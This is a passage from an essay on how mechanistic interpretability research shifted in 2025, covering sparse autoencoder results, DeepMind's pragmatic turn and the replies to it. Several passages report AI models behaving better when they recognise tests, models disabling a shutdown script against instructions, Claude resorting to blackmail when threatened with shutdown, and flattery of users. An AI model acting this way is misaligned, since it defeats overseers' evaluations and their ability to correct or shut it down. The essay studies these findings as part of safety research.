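Smith and colleagues weren't sure why the autoencoders did worse. Harmful intent may be too vague to reduce to a few features, or the autoencoders may have missed the right ones. The team would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone, but other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even where these had looked promising at first. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies, so the two are not independent. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had hoped for a different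 result, writing in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes did better at detecting deceptive behaviour, which is closer than a user's harmful intent to the threat described in Anthropic's papers.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later paper, bears more directly on the plan to list all of a model's features. It describes an experiment on artificial data into which researchers had put known features. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The similar figure for explained variation in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is therefore weak evidence of how many of Claude's true features the autoencoders had found.

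Smith's team decided to put less effort into autoencoders and suspected that the whole field had put too much into them. Like Segerie's criticism, the results gave researchers who feared a catastrophe a reason to look for other tools without giving them a reason to be less afraid.

### Judging research by what it achieves

In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that he had once seen a low chance of interpretability being an enormous success and now saw a high chance of it being a moderate one. Late that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the DeepMind team no longer aimed for complete reverse engineering. They asked researchers to start from something that would help the arrival of AGI go well, then choose a task on today's models to measure their progress towards it. They recommended trying the simplest methods first, including reading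 the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers could still explore freely, they said, but should stop after about two weeks to check whether they had found anything they could demonstrate.

In the main example, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts to obtain a direction that represented awareness of being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple method.

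This is more interesting to a sceptic than a list of features, because Anthropic had trained the model as a commercial product and nobody had planted its tendency to behave better when it recognised a test. Nanda and his co-authors acknowledge that the tests were contrived. They also acknowledge that the direction might have contained some concept of bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misconduct it seemed to uncover, though they doubt that this happened. The result also doesn't show that the model had a hidden goal, and it would take an audit that found one to really challenge someone who thinks scheming unlikely.

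In another example, Nanda's team investigated a finding that models solving mathematics problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow it. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Nanda told Wiblin that he wanted his team to tell decision makers when a demonstration wasn't frightening, so that they would believe the team when one was. That policy might eventually persuade more sceptics than a paper full of alarming features, but its immediate effect in this case was to give them one less reason to worry.

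Nanda and his co-authors did not try to persuade anyone of the danger. They addressed researchers "who share our goals" and gave making AGI go well as their main priority. They didn't much mind whether people still called their team a mechanistic interpretability team, as one would expect of people who came to the field for safety. In a footnote, they observed that safety researchers who like experiments have tended to be drawn to the field. This is further testimony, from people well placed to know, that the field attracted people already concerned about safety. Someone can want AGI to go well without expecting extinction if it doesn't, but Nanda at least considers the risk high.

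### The defence of understanding for its own sake

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argued that full reverse engineering was still viable, and that understanding a network's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. He pointed to progress on finding simpler circuits that faithfully describe a network's behaviour. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) had presented models trained to compute in simpler steps that people could trace. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*, the company conceded that mechanistic interpretability had so far been "less immediately useful" than other approaches, but thought it could in principle explain more.

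At an interpretability workshop that December, David Bau had to give his opinion of Nanda's post. He recalls in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) that he answered with the history of Venetian glassmaking. He argued that researchers should follow their curiosity, because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful.

Richard Ngo criticized Nanda's post, arguing that planning research around its impact steers people away from important discoveries. He had made much the same case against Segerie's post in 2023, but this time he used Newton and Darwin as examples. Rohin Shah, who works with Nanda at DeepMind, replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI.

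Ngo's position complicates the check. He defended open-ended science as a way of making AI safe, and he named interpretability as one of only two areas of safety research that he was confident did more good than harm. Someone who agreed with him could keep reverse engineering networks for years out of fear of a catastrophe. So researchers who stay may care about safety as much as those who leave, but disagree about what will help.

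Many people are also motivated by both scientific curiosity and concern about how AGI goes. Nanda and his co-authors replied sympathetically to an imagined objector who cares about scientific beauty as well as AGI going well, and said their own team disagreed about how much room to give curiosity. Lindsey's team, whose work was their main example, mostly follows its curiosity until it understands something, and only then looks for a task to confirm that understanding.

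### Amodei's appeal to danger

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a much more hopeful case in April 2025, shortly after DeepMind's results. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how it worked. He wanted something like a brain scan that could reveal whether a model tended to lie or seek power, or was vulnerable to jailbreaks, and he expected a reliable one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

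Amodei named the danger openly, but when he asked people to join he mostly gave other reasons. He told academics and independent researchers that interpretability felt like basic science and that much of it could be done without huge computers. He added that neuroscientists could collect data far more easily from artificial networks than from brains, and might learn something about brains in the process. He warned rival companies to invest in interpretability too, because Anthropic would try to use it to win customers in industries that need explanations for decisions. Olah had given existing researchers and neuroscientists much the same reasons in 2019. In both cases, joining for these reasons reveals little about whether a newcomer believed in catastrophic risk.

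Amodei seems to have known that his argument about danger would not convince everyone. He wrote that nobody had caught a model having power-hungry thoughts in real use, and that the theoretical arguments struck some people as compelling and others as laughable. He sympathised with both reactions. He thought it was hard to rally support because researchers could not see inside models to find firm evidence. On this view, interpretability would persuade sceptics later by finding that evidence.

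### What "actionable" offers academics

That July the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a workshop on making interpretability "actionable". By one attendee's account, someone asked the closing panel how to interest computer vision and language researchers in interpretability, which they often considered of little use. One panellist joked that there was no need to convince anyone, and that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, and then all the panellists admitted that it was less simple than that.

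The question was whether the research was useful, and nobody in this account proposed winning over other fields by explaining the danger. The same attendee thought many newcomers to interpretability were motivated by alignment, unlike researchers in an older tradition. In a talk at the workshop, Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania described working with astronomers on simulations of the universe and with doctors on labelling live video of gallbladder surgery.

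Wong later joined Saphra, Wiegreffe and others in writing a position paper on the subject. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues call research actionable if its findings about a model guide someone's actions towards a goal outside interpretability. They rate it by how precisely it describes the action and how well the researchers have tested whether it works. A claim that a finding "could help safety research" would score low on both. A method for editing a false fact stored in a model, with evidence that the edit works and leaves other abilities alone, would score high. They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones, such as rewriting the prompt.

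Safety is one of the uses that Orgad and colleagues discuss. They ask whether anyone could credibly claim that a model has no deceptive abilities without understanding how it makes decisions. But the definition equally covers a radiologist checking whether a diagnosis rests on relevant signs of disease and an engineer designing a more efficient network. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider safety the only goal that counts, some of whom regard better performance as a danger in itself. They want interpretability to serve both safety and performance.

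Academics therefore have a good reason to work on "actionable" interpretability even if they don't believe in catastrophic risk. Such work may also address their doubts about the field better than a warning would. Orgad and colleagues write that many kinds of interpretability research lack decisive evidence that they outperform other methods, and that this contributes to distrust among machine learning researchers. If interpretability researchers adopt shared tests, their field will look more like adversarial robustness, where anyone could try to beat a published score. Any growth that follows will be even harder to attribute to warnings of catastrophe.

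Some of the money still comes from people worried about AI risk. Two of the authors acknowledge support from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one through a grant for technical AI safety research. Other support came from the US National Science Foundation and a Chan Zuckerberg Initiative gift that established a Harvard institute for the study of intelligence. As with the robustness grants, the authors may not have shared all the funders' reasons for supporting this work.

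### Who moved and who stayed

No one seems to have recorded how many people left interpretability after 2024, or why. The changes researchers and companies have announced allow a partial comparison.

| Group | What it did | What could explain it apart from beliefs about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's team, Google DeepMind | Cut back on sparse autoencoders, then gave up full reverse engineering as its aim | Poor results, high costs, and more capable models to study |
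| Lindsey's team, Anthropic | Used simple internal methods to check a model before release | The company needs to test what it sells |
| OpenAI | Continued with reverse engineering, using specially trained networks | A company of its size can train its own |
| Goodfire | Moved from sparse autoencoders to the geometry of models' internal activity | A start-up needs methods its customers will pay for |
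| Authors of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Went on testing autoencoders | The disappointing results were themselves worth investigating |

Wiblin reports that DeepMind's autoencoders for Gemma 2 alone took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as training GPT-3. A team with no interest in safety might have cut back on autoencoders because of the expense. DeepMind did not abandon them completely. A few weeks after *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* appeared, the same forum carried the announcement of Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the company's public collection of autoencoders.

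Goodfire also changed its methods, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview in which its researchers also discussed balancing commercial growth with a public mission. The company still cited danger to explain why interpretability is needed. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives as examples ChatGPT's extreme flattery of users and tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. Nanda takes the blackmail less seriously. In Wiblin's summary, models also recommended self-preservation when told that they were advising other AI systems, which suggested that they were playing a role. Whatever its staff believe, a company selling interpretability has a commercial reason to present such behaviour as a problem that requires its product.

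Most interpretability researchers probably did not turn to practical tests, at least at first. Nanda and his co-authors thought that most still preferred curiosity-driven science. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that pragmatic interpretability occupied the equivalent of 30 to 60 people working full time, and Nanda put the whole field at a couple of hundred people. The two figures use different units, and the review's list of names for this approach includes Amodei, who runs a company, and the philosopher David Chalmers. Still, the figures suggest that pragmatists were a minority at the end of 2025. That could be because most researchers had come for the science, but it could equally be because they agreed with Gao and Ngo about safety, or because a doctoral student with three years of work on circuits could not start again in a few months.

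There is less evidence from universities. Of the papers submitted to the ICML workshop, 21.8% were criticised by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. This shows that many authors hadn't adopted the organisers' standard, but not how many people were entering or leaving the field. At Stanford, the reading list for Ganguli's course, *Applied Physics 293 Explainable AI*, includes *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* alongside reviews of other ways to explain models. A physics student could learn the safety argument there, though the course title doesn't mention safety and she may have enrolled for other reasons.

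Departures may also be easy to miss. When Nanda announced his change of direction, one long-standing critic of interpretability thanked him because "most people pivot quietly". Nanda's guides and mentoring have reached so many newcomers that some who dropped sparse autoencoders in 2026 may simply have been taking his advice.
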